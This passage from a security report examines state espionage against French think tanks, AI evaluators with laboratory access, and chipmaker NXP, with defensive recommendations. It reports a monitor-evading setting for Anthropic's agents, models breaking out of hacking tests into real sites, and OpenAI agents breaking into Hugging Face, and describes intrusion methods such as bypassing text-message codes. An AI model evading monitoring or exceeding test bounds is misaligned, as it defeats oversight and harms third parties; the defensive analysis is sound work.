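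Few of these items would look secret to the person who wrote them. But ANSSI warns that individually harmless details can become critical when combined, and two years of a director's email collects many of them in one place. The agency has also seen attackers use one victim's internal material to make convincing approaches to the next.

### Attempts and breaches in ANSSI's other cases

ANSSI also distinguishes targeting from compromise, and most of the think-tank cases in its 2024 assessment are only attempts.

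| Who was attacked | Group, and the state it reputedly serves | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The French think tank of the 2023 investigation | APT28 (Russia); an unnamed group (China) | Breach |
| Another French think tank, 2022 | APT28 | Attempt |
| A leading French think tank, 2022 | An unnamed group (Russia) | Attempt, apparently without success |
| Several researchers at a French think tank, 2023 | APT28 | Attempt to steal their personal logins |
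| A lower-profile French think tank, 2023 | APT28 and Winter Vivern (both Russia) | Attempt |
| A senior manager at a French think tank, 2023 | Kimsuky (North Korea) | Attempt |
| Western specialists on the Middle East, from 2021 | Charming Kitten (Iran) | Some breaches |

That makes five attempts on French think tanks in two years, besides the breach. These cases don't show how often attacks succeed, because a think tank is much more likely to call ANSSI about a breach than about a strange email, and nobody counts the emails that people delete. ANSSI also writes that APT28 took part in several other compromises of French or Western think tanks, mainly since 2022, although the French cases it then describes are attempts.

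Press reports often don't distinguish between organizations that were targeted and those that were compromised. In April 2025 the French government said that attackers using APT28's methods had targeted or compromised around ten French entities since 2021. TechRadar's *France accuses Russian GRU hackers of targeting French organizations* quotes the statement but reports at least a dozen breaches in its own summary.

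The pretexts resembled those in the TA419 case. Kimsuky's message seems to have been part of a campaign in which a supposed journalist asked experts on North Korea to review an article. Charming Kitten sent conference invitations and interview requests, sometimes in the name of a researcher whose account it had already taken over. Someone also used a French scientist's identity on LinkedIn to befriend other researchers, and eventually sent them fake Zoom links that installed malware.

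### Whether the findings extend to AI policy institutes

These think tanks and experts all worked on defence, foreign policy or a particular region, not AI policy. One reason to apply the findings to AI policy is that attackers may have a similar motive. ANSSI thinks that North Korea targets specialists in nuclear non-proliferation because they can influence the sanctions against it. Specialists in chip export controls can similarly influence the restrictions on China.

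ANSSI (2025) lists think tanks and research bodies among the main victims of APT28's campaigns in 2024, alongside governments and diplomats. Its overview of 2025 mentions a breach at a French research institute, where attackers got into "resources of interest" for reasons that ANSSI could not establish. That institute is similar to an AI policy institute, and TA419 targeted AI policy experts by email in 2026, but no breach of an AI policy institute seems to have been publicly confirmed yet.

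Education and research accounted for 34% of the 1,366 incidents that ANSSI recorded in 2025, or about 460, more than any other sector. This figure is of little help in judging the threat from states, because criminals looking for easy targets carried out a significant portion of the incidents. ANSSI also attributes the high share partly to the sector's many public bodies, which tend to report even minor incidents.

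### Which of ANSSI's recommendations would have helped

ANSSI ends its 2024 assessment with eight recommendations. How the attackers got in is unknown, so it is impossible to say which recommendations would have kept them out, but some would fairly clearly have reduced what they got.

**Data.** ANSSI recommends making a detailed inventory of data, labelling what is sensitive and giving people access only to what they need. Restricting access limits what an intruder can open after taking over one account. ANSSI also wants the label in file and folder names. This helps staff, but a thief can also use the labels to choose what to copy first, so labelled folders need tighter access than the rest.

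The inventory is a good opportunity to delete things, although ANSSI does not say so. An intruder who reads a mailbox for D years, when its owner keeps R years of old mail, sees

R + D

years of correspondence. With ten years of old mail and a two-year intrusion, that is twelve years. If the owner keeps only one year, it is three. Deletion works even when every other defence has failed, and it costs almost nothing. Material that the institute has to keep can go into an encrypted archive that is not connected to the network.

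ANSSI recommends a second login step for email, which would have made the directors' accounts harder to take over with stolen passwords alone. A passkey is the best kind. ANSSI also recommends checking forwarding rules regularly. An attacker who gets into a mailbox can set it to forward copies of new messages, and the copies keep going out after the owner changes the password.

ANSSI recommends a risk assessment that covers partners and service providers as well as the institute itself. Done properly, it would have listed the directory trusts, and someone could then have asked whether each was still needed.

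ANSSI wants work devices kept up to date, software only from approved sources, and no administrator rights for ordinary users. These rules might have stopped the reputedly Chinese group from installing its tools, unless it had already obtained an administrator's account. For trips abroad, ANSSI suggests a separate laptop that holds only the non-sensitive files needed for the trip.

**Backups.** Offline backups protect against ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, and against the loss of an outside service. They would not have stopped this breach, because a spy copies files and leaves the originals in place. Attackers can also steal backups, so ANSSI recommends protecting their confidentiality. After a two-year intrusion, recent backups of whole systems may contain the attackers' tools, so it is safer to restore only documents and rebuild the machines from scratch.

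The last recommendation is to follow news about threats, for example on ANSSI's website. This is sensible, but the think tank most needed someone to monitor its own network.

### Finding an intruder who has been there for years

Attackers of this kind try hard to avoid detection. APT28 broke into poorly monitored devices such as routers on French networks and avoided installing backdoors, which are hidden ways back in that a scan might find, according to The Record's *France accuses Russian state hackers of targeting government systems, universities, think tanks*. In other French cases, possibly the work of a different group with Russian links, ANSSI found that attackers copied mailboxes only during working hours on working days, so an alarm for overnight logins would have missed them.

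The traces that do remain are mostly in logs, the automatic records of who signed in, from where, and what they opened. Many organisations delete these after a few months to save space. If an intrusion lasts two years and the victim keeps logs for six months, investigators can see only the last quarter of it, and the logs that would show how the attackers got in are gone. Cloud services make investigations harder because the provider holds the logs. In one major case in 2025, ANSSI and the victim could not establish whether attackers had got into the victim's cloud systems, because they had trouble retrieving the records.

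A small institute cannot employ people to watch screens around the clock, but it can keep two years of sign-in records, including those from cloud services, and store a copy where its ordinary administrators cannot delete it. Every few months, someone should go through a short list:

- sign-ins from networks that the account's owner does not recognise
- forwarding rules, and outside apps that have permission to read mail or files
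- accounts with administrator rights, especially new ones
- logins to or from a partner's directory by people who are not working on the joint project
- routers and other network equipment with missing updates

This would take perhaps a day each quarter. It would not catch every intruder, since one who uses a director's own laptop leaves nothing unusual in the sign-in records. But it could plausibly shorten a two-year intrusion to a few months, so the attacker would miss most of the drafts.

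ANSSI advises caution when an institute finds signs of a breach, because shutting machines down can destroy evidence, and closing the one known entry point too early can make others harder to find. In the French case, a clean-up that removed only APT28's tools would have left the other group's in place. Institutes without their own security staff should have the number of an incident-response firm or the national agency before a breach happens.

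### Security and openness in research

Some of ANSSI's advice conflicts with how researchers work. ANSSI tells staff with access to strategic information not to open messages of unknown origin, although it also notes that researchers regularly deal with new contacts. Anyone who followed this advice literally would miss sources, invitations and job applicants. Checking unexpected messages through another channel takes longer than deleting them, but it allows researchers to keep dealing with new contacts.

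In a 2025 report on British AI research, the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, described a "fundamental tension" between academic freedom and research security, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK AI Research Under Threat From Nation-State Hackers*. Journals often reject papers submitted without shared data and code, and researchers discuss early results freely with colleagues elsewhere. The institute named China, Russia, North Korea and Iran as the most serious threats.

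Research security involves more than protection from hacking. Verfassungsblog's *As Open as Necessary* (2025) explains that it covers misuse and undue influence by outsiders as well as espionage. Much of the Turing Institute's report concerns risks that no login check can prevent, such as academics accepting money from dubious sources or taking better-paid jobs with organisations linked to hostile states.

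For a policy institute, the conflict is smaller than it seems. The Turing Institute worries a good deal about what foreign states can do with published work, while ANSSI's measures protect unpublished work. An institute could follow nearly all of ANSSI's recommendations without publishing any less. It could even be more open about its conclusions, since it would have less reason to fear theft of the unpublished work behind them.

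The Turing Institute wants universities to assess the risks of AI research before publication, with committees to help researchers do it, according to ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations*. The argument is that individual academics now make these judgements alone, often without knowing much about the threats. But the institute concedes that researchers find it hard to foresee how others might exploit early-stage work, and a committee would find it hard too. Review would also take time, and a paper on a bill is nearly useless if it appears after the vote. A policy institute would therefore do better to review only projects that use confidential data or could help someone build something dangerous.

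The proposals about training and advice would restrict openness less. *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), an announcement by Cardiff University, where some of the co-authors are based, says that new staff and research students should have security training before their institution can receive grants. It also calls for regular government guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk. The official guidance is not binding, comes from many departments and gives researchers little incentive to follow it. Clearer advice would save them time and help those who want to work with foreign colleagues but are unsure whether they should.

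Openness and security do conflict over deletion. If a researcher destroys interview notes a year after publication, neither critics who doubt the findings nor historians can consult them. The encrypted offline archive solves most of this problem, provided the institute decides in advance who may open it and for what reason. Confidential remarks from officials are a harder case, because an official may have spoken only on condition that no record would survive.

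## Outside evaluators that hold laboratories' secrets

A policy institute can limit what a spy finds by deleting old files and keeping few of its clients' papers. Outside evaluators, organisations independent of a laboratory that test its models or audit its safety practices, can do less of this because they need the laboratory's secrets for their work. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot publish all safety-relevant information because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Instead, it shows much of this information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

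Until recently, most outside evaluators only tested a nearly finished model over the internet shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Apollo, itself an evaluator, wants embedded evaluators, who work inside a laboratory with access close to an employee's.

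According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the first such assessment took place in March 2026. One person from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

### The pledges, the accord and the audit laws

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, is in the lowest, where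 evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face, but OpenAI's agents recently broke into Hugging Face, so it would be an odd choice from a security point of view.

OpenAI announced assessment agreements with four research organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce will run a six-week pilot starting in early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

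Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI also signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI counts its new assessments towards the accord. Because Nvidia signed, an auditor could hold a chip designer's secrets as well as a laboratory's.

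State law makes the exposure more permanent. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year, from 2028, to audit their compliance with the law's safety requirements. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A company can let a pledge lapse, but an annual legal duty regularly sends sensitive papers to outside firms, which gives spies repeated, predictable chances to obtain them.

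### What a state would gain from each kind of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access to a model into three levels. At AL1, evaluators can question the model and read its answers, but learn little else. At AL2, they also see some of the model's internal numbers and receive substantial information about how the company built and tested it. At AL3, they have full access to the model's internal workings and can train it further for a test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also covers access to material outside the model, such as source code, logs and company records.

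| What the evaluator receives | What a state could gain |
|---|---|
| An unreleased model | Early knowledge of what a rival's next model can do; answers on which to train its own model |
| A version without safeguards | Help with hacking or weapons that the public version refuses to give |
| Internal documents | Training methods, plans and the company's own view of its weaknesses |
| Incident logs | Which kinds of behaviour the company fails to notice, and how fast it reacts |
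| A staff account | A starting point inside the laboratory, and colleagues who expect to be helpful |

An evaluator who tests a model remotely normally gets a key, a secret code that identifies the evaluator's requests. A thief with the key can use the model but does not get its weights, and loses access when the laboratory cancels the key. But Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out that leaked keys can stay valid for months, and that stolen credentials are one of the most common ways that attackers get into an organisation.

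Deeper access can also reveal how a model is built. At each step a language model converts an internal list of h numbers, x, into a score for every word or part of a word that could come next:

z = Wx

W is a fixed table with one row for each possible next word and h columns. The number of possible words is usually much larger than h, so the scores can vary in only h independent ways. Anyone who collects enough full sets of scores can work out h, which indicates the model's size. Laboratories can make this harder by returning fewer or less exact scores and limiting requests. A model's size would be useful to a state, but much less useful than a training recipe.

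Laboratories give evaluators versions of their models without safeguards because evaluators learn little about what a model could do if it refuses every dangerous question. Such a version is more useful to an attacker who lacks good hackers or weapons scientists than to a leading power that employs many of both. OpenAI has provided models with and without safety measures to groups that test for cyber and biological risks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Where needed, OpenAI also agrees not to retain data from the tests. This keeps the evaluator's questions private, but it could also leave OpenAI without a record of what a thief asked the model.

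Evaluators write some of the most sensitive documents themselves. In its March assessment, METR found that changing a single setting could disguise the activity of Anthropic's internal agents, making the company much less likely to monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. An intruder who read METR's notes before Anthropic fixed the flaw would not have needed that knowledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible, but until the repairs are finished, the unpublished draft is a list of open weaknesses.

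A staff account exposes whatever its user can open and whatever colleagues will tell that user. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, so an attacker who took over an evaluator's staff account could ask employees for information. Because the companies announce who their evaluators are, attackers can also write to employees in an evaluator's name, as TA419 wrote to policy experts in the name of an Anthropic employee. The phone check that protects policy experts also works here.

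One evaluator may also hold information from several companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all answered a detailed questionnaire from METR about their models' capabilities, their internal use of AI and how they monitor it, and some of the answers included information that wasn't public. A spy who broke into METR could compare the four companies without having to break into each one. METR can reduce this risk by storing each company's answers separately and giving different staff access to each set.

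No state breach of an AI evaluator appears to be publicly known. This is only slightly reassuring, because embedded assessments began recently and experts RAND interviewed said that most sophisticated state attacks never become public. Confidentiality agreements might also discourage an evaluator from announcing a breach. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat nearly all non-public information about the company as confidential, including the contract's own terms.

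### What the published terms say about security

The same excerpts require evaluators to "take all actions reasonably necessary" to protect confidential information, including procedures that minimise unauthorised use or disclosure. In its accompanying post, OpenAI says that the most sensitive kinds of access require "strict security measures", but does not describe them. A small evaluator could not tell from the post whether it needed passkeys and encrypted laptops or a guarded room.

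More is public about the embedded assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for a secure on-site environment and for cooling-off periods, which generally delay an evaluator's move to a competitor. Transluce's announcement says that OpenAI will provide the on-site devices and screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It gives no security requirements for Transluce's own offices, where staff will presumably plan some of the tests and discuss the findings. Anthropic's laptops protect METR's work in a similar way, as long as nobody copies notes onto another machine.

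Government institutes also test unreleased models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's voluntary cooperation with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Protecting what they receive matters at least as much for such institutes as for a nonprofit, because they test for the abilities that foreign militaries care about most. They can get advice from their governments' security services, but they are also more obvious targets.

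The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, and to give them "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues complain that the code does not specify what access this requires in practice, and propose AL1, AL2 and AL3 as interpretations of the three standards. If they are right, two companies could both follow the code while one only lets evaluators ask its model questions and the other gives them nearly full access. An evaluator cannot budget for security until it knows which it will get.

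These arrangements seem to have developed case by case. In August 2026, after two incidents at outside testers, OpenAI announced a review of how it sets expectations for isolating tests, handling credentials, monitoring and reporting incidents. The review suggests that OpenAI did not have one settled set of terms for all its testers.

### Testing at the laboratory or at the evaluator's office

An evaluator can work on the laboratory's systems or connect to the model from its own.

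| | On the laboratory's systems | On the evaluator's systems |
|---|---|---|
| Leak risk | Material can stay on company devices, but evaluators see more of it | Evaluators hold less, but keys and results travel to a place that is usually less secure |
| Independence | The laboratory approves the people and can watch their work | Evaluators choose their own staff and methods, but must trust what the laboratory sends |
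| Cost to a small organisation | Staff are away for weeks or months, though the laboratory can supply equipment | The organisation needs its own secure computers and somebody to run them |

Charnock, Williams and colleagues prefer on-site work for deep access, mainly because the laboratory can use company-managed devices, escorts and secure review rooms. They concede that evaluators on-site also overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their task. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker is four times as likely to get into the evaluator's systems as the laboratory's. On-site work is then safer as long as it exposes less than four times as much information as off-site work. A laboratory can keep the exposure well below that by giving evaluators access only to what their assessment requires and logging what they open.

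The two incidents that led to OpenAI's review show how hard it is to secure a test environment. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute began a hacking test on 25 July with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off and internet access on. Models from OpenAI and another laboratory went beyond the simulated networks they were supposed to attack. The institute detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. At Irregular, a private testing firm, a configuration mistake connected a supposedly isolated test to the internet. The made-up target had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into that site.

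No state took part in either incident, so neither is evidence of espionage. But both organisations specialise in this work, and a small nonprofit might not have the monitoring to detect a similar mistake or an intruder.

On-site work shifts much of the equipment cost to the laboratory. OpenAI will pay for Transluce's computing and provide devices and temporary workspace, while Transluce takes no payment for the pilot. The evaluator's main remaining expense is staff time. Apollo's six staff for four months amount to two person-years, which a small organisation may have to take from its other research.

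The main argument for evaluators having their own systems is that it makes them more independent. A laboratory that can watch an evaluator's tests may learn how to pass them. It also controls what evidence the evaluator can get. When METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they had six days on-site, could not question the model involved, and left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A right to broader access and more time could have solved those problems, but better equipment would not have.

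In an intermediate arrangement, an evaluator can send its tests to the laboratory, which runs them and returns the results. This leaks very little information and costs the evaluator almost nothing, but the evaluator has to trust that the laboratory ran the tests properly. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer that keep each side's data hidden from the other, could reduce the need for trust. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient for large computations.

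For now, evaluators should probably run ordinary question-and-answer tests from their own offices, using access keys that expire after a few days, and handle internal documents and safeguard-free models only on the laboratory's equipment. This would let them keep some independence without having to build a smaller version of the laboratory's security.

### Security as a reason to keep critics out

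A laboratory that may refuse access on security grounds can also use those grounds to refuse people it dislikes. OpenAI's terms make this possible. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agreement with Apollo lets the company withhold information because of "security risks", among other reasons, and choose which employees the assessors may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Transluce's announcement confirms that OpenAI must approve Transluce's embedded staff and decides on any requests for further access.

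Some restrictions have a good security reason but still make an assessment worse. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticised OpenAI for giving none of the assessors access to its internal Slack messages. Sharing all of them with outsiders could be a security risk, because they mix safety discussions with personal information and business plans. But employees might also admit in them that a safeguard does not work. Readers who see only the finished report cannot tell which consideration led OpenAI to refuse access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

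Strict security rules could also exclude small evaluators unintentionally. If laboratories required every evaluator to have an office that could resist a leading state (RAND's SL4), most nonprofits would drop out and large consultancies would remain. Anthropic has already named Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. The two companies also run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The rules could therefore favour the evaluators with the strongest commercial reasons to go easy on a laboratory. Letting small organisations use the laboratory's equipment avoids this, but makes them depend on the laboratory for access.

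That dependence is less of a problem if refusals are visible. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Charnock, Williams and colleagues go further, proposing that developers grant every request unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. None of these measures would force a laboratory to reverse a refusal.

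Excluding individuals is harder to police, because a company can rarely publish its doubts about somebody's background. States have a similar power over international nuclear inspections. They must consent to each inspector that the International Atomic Energy Agency assigns to them, partly so they can protect industrial secrets. But a laboratory could publish its criteria in advance and apply the same ones to its own staff. If it would hire an engineer with a certain background to work on the same systems, it has no good security reason to reject an evaluator with that background. A public body could also do the vetting, perhaps linked to an auditor registry like California's, so that an evaluator would need to pass only once. The laboratory could still object to a particular person, but it would have to give its reasons to someone outside the company.

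## The theft of chip designs from NXP

Unlike AI evaluators, chip companies are publicly known to have lost files to patient, well-equipped attackers. The best-known European victim is NXP, a chipmaker based in Eindhoven, the Netherlands. In November 2023 the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that a group known as Chimera had been inside NXP's network from late 2017 to early 2020.

Companies that design AI chips keep files like NXP's on similar networks, and their engineers have the same need to share them. NXP itself does not make the chips that laboratories use to train AI models. It wrote in its annual report for 2020 that most of its revenue came from makers of cars, industrial and connected devices, mobile products and communication networks.

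### Two years inside the network

NXP has not published an account of the intrusion. The details come from NRC and two technical reports on the same group. The Dutch security company Fox-IT and its parent NCC Group published one in January 2021 without naming the victims. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft wrote the other, about attacks on chip companies in Taiwan.

The attackers began with logins from earlier data leaks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese hackers steal chip designs from major Dutch semiconductor company*. This works because people reuse passwords. If one employee in 1,000 uses the same password at work and on a website that has leaked it, attackers can log in to ten accounts at a company with 10,000 employees. The group also tries a few common passwords on many accounts, according to MITRE's *Chimera* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods.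 This is less likely to lock an account than trying many passwords on the same one.

Computable reports that the attackers got past the second step of NXP's logins by changing the phone numbers attached to employees' accounts, so that the codes came to them. A code sent by text message confirms only that someone has the phone on file, so anyone who can change that number can pass the check.

Once inside, the hackers looked for protected servers with chip designs. They returned every few weeks to look for new material and took it out through cloud storage such as OneDrive, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese hackers caught stealing chip designs from Dutch semiconductor firm NXP*. They also read employees' mail. Van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* says that they took "large amounts" of sensitive data, but that it is unclear which designs and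 software this included.

More is publicly known about what the group did inside Taiwanese companies. CyCraft's *Chimera APT Threat Report* describes two victims, both leaders in their part of the market. One was already paying CyCraft to monitor its systems. The malicious activity there lasted two days in December 2019, during which the attackers compromised 15 machines and six accounts. The other company noticed something odd while upgrading its network. The attackers had been there for more than 13 months and had reached 24 machines and eight accounts. CyCraft sells monitoring, so it benefits from this comparison, and two cases cannot show how much monitoring helps in general.

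Judging by their names, the files taken from the second company appear to include a product roadmap, chip documents and material about its software development kit, the tools that customers use to program a chip. At both companies, the attackers changed the login directory to accept an extra master password for any account. Employees' own passwords still worked, so they had no reason to report a problem. No public evidence shows that the group changed the login directory at NXP.

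CyCraft says the office networks were so weak because Taiwan's chipmakers had put more effort into protecting factory machines, since a stopped factory is very expensive. In 2018 the WannaCry ransomware shut some plants of TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, for a day and cost it $256 million. By contrast, a company may never notice that somebody has copied a design, and even if it does, it has no clear figure for the loss.

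### Discovery through an airline

In September 2019, hackers got into the reservation systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline owned by KLM. Fox-IT investigated and found traffic between the hackers and internet addresses in Eindhoven that belonged to NXP. Van Gerven reports that the connections came from NXP's addresses, but Computable reports that the hackers connected to them. NXP learned of the compromise in January 2020, and Fox-IT then helped it remove the intruders.

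SC Media writes that nobody would have detected the theft without the Transavia case. That can't be verified, but NXP had by then missed the attackers for about two years. According to Security Magazine, Fox-IT and NCC Group say the group has stayed undetected elsewhere for up to three years.

The two companies had moderate confidence that one group, serving Chinese interests, was behind the intrusions they investigated. CyCraft's *Threat Attribution* identifies that group as Chimera with high confidence. Of 67 techniques seen in the two sets of attacks, 42 appeared in both, but many of the 42 are things that most intruders do, such as listing user accounts or logging in with a stolen password. CyCraft warns that Chinese groups share tools, and notes that both sets of attackers worked in the time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich, which contains China but also Taiwan, Singapore and the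 Philippines. The shared copy of a tool for sending files to cloud storage is better evidence, because it is less common than the other programs.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Targeting of Dutch chipmaker NXP* (2023), an entry in a database of state cyber operations, lists China as the suspected sponsor.

### What NXP said about the damage

NXP described the intrusion in two sentences of its 2020 annual report, writing that it had become aware of "a compromise of certain of our systems" and that this had caused no material damage. It did not mention China, designs or how long the intrusion lasted. When NRC's story appeared almost four years after the discovery, NXP confirmed that the attackers had taken intellectual property. According to SC Media, NXP said it had kept quiet because the risk of anyone using the data to copy its products was low.

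In a report to investors, a "material" effect is one large enough to matter to them. A theft that is immaterial in this sense can still be very useful to the thief, who may save years of work without taking any customers from NXP. The company also said it could not be sure the breach would have no material effect later.

The argument about copying is fairly good, because copying a chip is hard. But it does not cover the mailboxes, or someone studying a design to find weaknesses in products that contain the chip.

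Fox-IT and NCC Group published the attackers' methods a year after the discovery, which probably limited the harm that NXP's silence did to other chip companies. Those companies could search their own networks for the same traces without knowing whose network the traces came from. Publishing such findings can also reveal more victims. According to slides by CyCraft, feedback on its report showed that the group had attacked more than seven Taiwanese chip companies, along with subsidiaries and competitors. NXP's silence mainly harmed its customers, who could not ask whether the stolen files included anything of theirs.

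### What a chip design is worth to a thief

A chip design exists in several forms. Engineers first write code that describes what the chip should do. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates, which engineers then develop into a layout that shows where each gate and wire goes. A factory uses the layout to make masks, the stencils for printing the circuit on silicon.

The code is usually the most useful form of a chip design to steal, because a thief's engineers can read it, change it and adapt it to a different factory. The layout follows the rules of one factory's process, so moving it to another factory means redoing much of the work. Test results and notes on failed versions can also save a competitor from repeating expensive mistakes.

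None of these files contains the skill to make the chip. NXP wrote that its production processes need costly equipment and constant changes to improve yield, the share of chips that work, and that it can get some of the equipment and materials from only a few suppliers. A simple model of yield is

Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip and D is the number of serious defects per unit of area. In a good factory, D might be 0.1 per square centimetre. About 90% of small chips of 1 cm² then work, and about 45% of chips of 8 cm², which is roughly the size of the largest AI chips. In a poor factory with D = 1, the share for the small chip falls to 37%, and for the large one to about one in 3,000. Designers add spare circuits so that a chip can survive some defects, so real figures are less extreme. Still, the design of a big AI chip is much less useful to somebody with a poor factory than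 the design of a small chip for a car.

Stolen designs also lose value over time. NXP describes product life cycles as relatively short, with prices falling steadily as better products arrive. Car parts are an exception, because carmakers take longer to design them and may then keep a supplier for years. A car chip design stolen in 2019 could therefore have stayed useful longer than a phone chip design stolen the same day.

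Export controls change the calculation in two ways. Roughly, the value of a stolen design is

V = S + q × M

Here S is what the thief saves in its own design work, M is what it gains from having chips it cannot buy, and q is the chance that it can manufacture them. If the chips are on sale, M is close to zero. Suppose S is $20 million, and a ban on sales raises M to $500 million. With a 30% chance of manufacturing the chips, the design is worth $170 million to the thief. If governments also ban the sale of chipmaking machines and q falls to 2%, the value drops to $30 million. The numbers are invented, but a ban on chips makes designs more attractive to thieves, and a ban on machines makes them less attractive. The second ban also gives thieves a reason to target the companies that make the machines, because their know-how would raise q.

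The intruders arrived in late 2017, so they cannot have come because NXP stopped shipping to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. That happened in 2020, while NXP waited for export licences. A company cut off in this way would have more use for NXP's designs than one that can order the chips.

### Controls that would have stopped or exposed the theft

| Stage at NXP | Control | Cost to engineers |
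|---|---|---|
| Entry with leaked or guessed passwords | Passkeys; rejecting passwords that appear in known leaks | A few minutes to set up, and a spare key to look after |
| Changed phone numbers | An existing key or a check in person before any change; an alert to the old number | Perhaps half a day's work after losing a phone |
| Search for designs on protected servers | A separate design network with its own accounts, and access by project | Slower sharing, and a wait for approval when joining a project |
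| Return visits for two years | Copies of login records that intruders cannot delete; questions about logins from unfamiliar networks | An occasional phone call |
| Removal through cloud storage | Access to the company's own cloud accounts only; an alarm on the total amount sent out | No quick access to partners' folders, and less privacy |
| Discovery through another victim | A regular search for traces that security companies publish | None |

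The first two controls are cheap and would probably have kept these attackers out, at least for a while. Attackers who kept coming back for two years would likely have tried something else, so the other controls matter too.

The separate design network would inconvenience engineers the most. They would open designs through a remote window on a server, and files would leave the network only through a checkpoint, where a colleague or a program approves each transfer. A chip designer constantly sends files to the factory, to customers and to contractors who draw parts of the layout. If each of 20 transfers a week waits an hour, a project will slip, and people under pressure will look for ways round the checkpoint. It is more sensible to approve regular recipients in advance and review each transfer only for new ones.

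CyCraft points out that malicious software can spread very quickly once it gets into an isolated network. Companies tend to assume that isolated machines are safe and update them less often. The design network therefore needs its own monitoring. Letting machines run only approved programs helps, but the attackers in Taiwan got round this by using tools built into the operating system.

The last stage of the theft used cloud storage. BushidoToken (2020) notes in *Intelligence & Analysis report* that defenders often cannot block such services because staff use them for legitimate work. A company can instead allow OneDrive only for its own accounts, which stops an intruder from uploading to an account elsewhere. An alarm for data theft should count everything a user sends out over a week or a month. In one of the Taiwanese cases, the attackers set their archive program to split files into 71-megabyte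 pieces, which an alarm for single large uploads might have missed.

Login instructions are another weak point. SC Media's *Hackers hijacked cloud accounts of high-tech and aviation firms* warns, based on findings from Fox-IT and NCC Group, about passwords and remote-access guides kept in plain text on servers connected to the internet. A guide written to help new engineers connect from home is just as useful to an intruder. If the guide is moved behind the login, a new engineer only has to call the help desk once to get connected.

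NXP may have introduced many of these controls since. Its February 2025 filing, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *NXP Semiconductors N.V. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2025), describes efforts to protect intellectual property and manufacturing, and security checks on suppliers. It doesn't give enough detail to show whether an attacker could still get from an ordinary employee's account to the designs.

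### Campaigns against Taiwan's chip industry since 2024

Most of the world's advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and Chinese-aligned groups have recently targeted the companies around its chip factories more often. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* (2025) describes three groups that sent phishing emails to the industry between March and June 2025, and a fourth that did so in October 2024. Before March 2025, Proofpoint had seen only sporadic attempts. Its labels for the groups begin with UNK because it hasn't watched them long enough to give them permanent names.

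| Group and date | People approached | Pretext | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNK_ColtCentury, October 2024 | Legal staff at a chip company | A harmless opening message | None reported |
| UNK_SparkyCarp, March 2025 | A chip company that it had also targeted in November 2024 | A warning about account security, with a relayed login | None reported |
| UNK_DropPitch, April–May 2025 | Analysts of Taiwanese chip companies at several large investment banks | A proposal from an invented investment firm | Attackers typed commands on infected machines; owners not named |
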